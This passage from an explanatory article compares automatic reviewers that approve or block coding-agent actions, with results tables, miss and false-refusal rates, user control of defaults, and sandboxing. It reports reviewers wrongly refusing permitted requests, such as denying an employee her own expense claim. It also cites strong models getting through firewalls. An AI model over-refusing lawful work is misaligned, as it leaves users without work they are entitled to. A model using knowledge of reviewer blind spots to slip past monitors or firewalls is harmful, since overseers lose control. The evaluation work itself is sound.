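| Reviewer | Forbidden actions that ran (of 80) | Lawful actions that ran (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 0 | 80 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 14 | 72 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 |
| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 |
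| Nemotron | 58 | 76 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 |

Two reviewers made no mistakes. A model can evidently judge permission well if it has a written policy and the relevant evidence. In Ji and colleagues' test, the requests were vaguer and the reviewer lacked some of the facts. A user who wants a reviewer to enforce a distinction should therefore state it where the reviewer can read it. Recognising harmful content isn't enough to judge permission. Qwen3Guard, which the researchers included as a comparison, applies fixed content-safety categories, and a refund doesn't look unsafe under any of them.

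A reviewer that scores perfectly on one kind of policy can do worse on another. Jing and colleagues also gave three of the reviewers 1,215 requests from published access-control policies, for which software could compute the right answer. Qwen3.5-27B was right 99.1% of the time. Safeguard was right 84.2% of the time, mostly because it wrongly refused 174 of the 767 requests that the policies allowed. In one case it denied an employee access to an expense claim she had submitted herself.

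Adding a second reviewer can help or hurt when both must approve a request. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to the weaker Qwen3.5-9B prevented 260 of the weaker model's 261 wrong approvals and blocked only eight lawful requests it had allowed. Adding Safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B prevented that model's single wrong approval but blocked 171 lawful requests it had allowed. Adding Safeguard is therefore worthwhile only if one wrong approval does more harm than 171 wrong refusals.

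A reviewer can also look safe because the software can't read its answers. In one version of the test, Qwen3.5-9B had to list its evidence along with its verdict. None of the 80 forbidden actions ran, but only 10 of the 80 lawful ones did. The software couldn't read most of the answers, and it blocked any action without a readable verdict. The model had correctly refused 22 of the forbidden actions, and the software blocked the other 58 only because of the format. Once the researchers enforced a valid format, 71 lawful actions ran and still no forbidden ones.

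### Whether users can see and change the defaults

Michael and Roesner object that commercial agents tend to offer either frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer that users can barely see or control. In the Claude chatbot, for example, users can't turn off the hidden review behind "Needs approval" without blocking the tool. In Codex, users can switch automatic review on and off, but only for all tools in a session at once.

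The objection is weaker for Claude Code. Users can turn auto mode off, print every built-in rule, add or replace rules in ordinary language, and restore the originals. They can also see a list of actions the reviewer recently blocked, with the rule given in each denial notice. If they add "ask" rules, they will still get a prompt for those actions in auto mode.

Users can change the rules, but many may not. The published list of default blocks has dozens of items, and Anthropic changed it in at least eight releases. Few users are likely to keep up with it, given how few read much shorter permission lists. A command can draft the environment entries from the user's project and recent sessions, but she has to accept or discard the whole draft before she can edit single entries. If she writes her own list and omits the marker that keeps the defaults, she discards every built-in rule on that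 list. She can't edit the fixed template, which contains the reviewer's instructions for interpreting her words.

She also gets one-sided feedback, because every false alarm appears in her list of denials, while a miss looks like any other action that ran. A user who adjusts the rules only in response to this feedback will tend to loosen them.

### Judging actions or limiting access

Willison would rather restrict what an agent can reach than have a model judge each action. He wants coding agents to run in a sandbox, an isolated environment with fixed limits on files and network connections. These limits allow or block the same actions every time, but an AI reviewer may not. Jing and colleagues' results support him on this point. Given the same prompt and the same 80 lawful requests, Qwen3.5-9B allowed 57, 41 and 71 of them in three runs.

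In August, Willison preferred auto mode to constant approvals but still wanted a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. His reason was that the strongest models have proved very good at getting through firewalls when their instructions seem to come from a credible source.

Anthropic replies that sandboxes are safe but take a lot of maintenance. Somebody has to configure each new capability, and a task that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. A limit on access also can't separate items that the same permission covers. If a user's account can cancel both her own jobs and a colleague's, a sandbox that lets the agent cancel jobs lets it cancel both. Telling the two kinds of job apart requires either narrower permissions on the account or a judgement about each action.

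Access limits and an automatic reviewer can work together, and Anthropic recommended isolated environments when it launched auto mode. If access limits made 70% of an agent's harmful actions impossible and the reviewer's miss rate stayed the same for the rest, 70% fewer harmful actions would get through than with the reviewer alone.

| Reviewer's miss rate | Harmful actions that run without limits | With limits |
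|---|---|---|
| 17% | 17% | 5% |
| 70% | 70% | 21% |

The limits prevent far more harm in the second row, where the reviewer has to interpret an ambiguous request. A user who gives coarse instructions therefore gains most from restricting access first. She could let the agent move her mail to a recoverable trash folder but not empty it. If the reviewer then misread "delete what I no longer need", she could still restore the messages.
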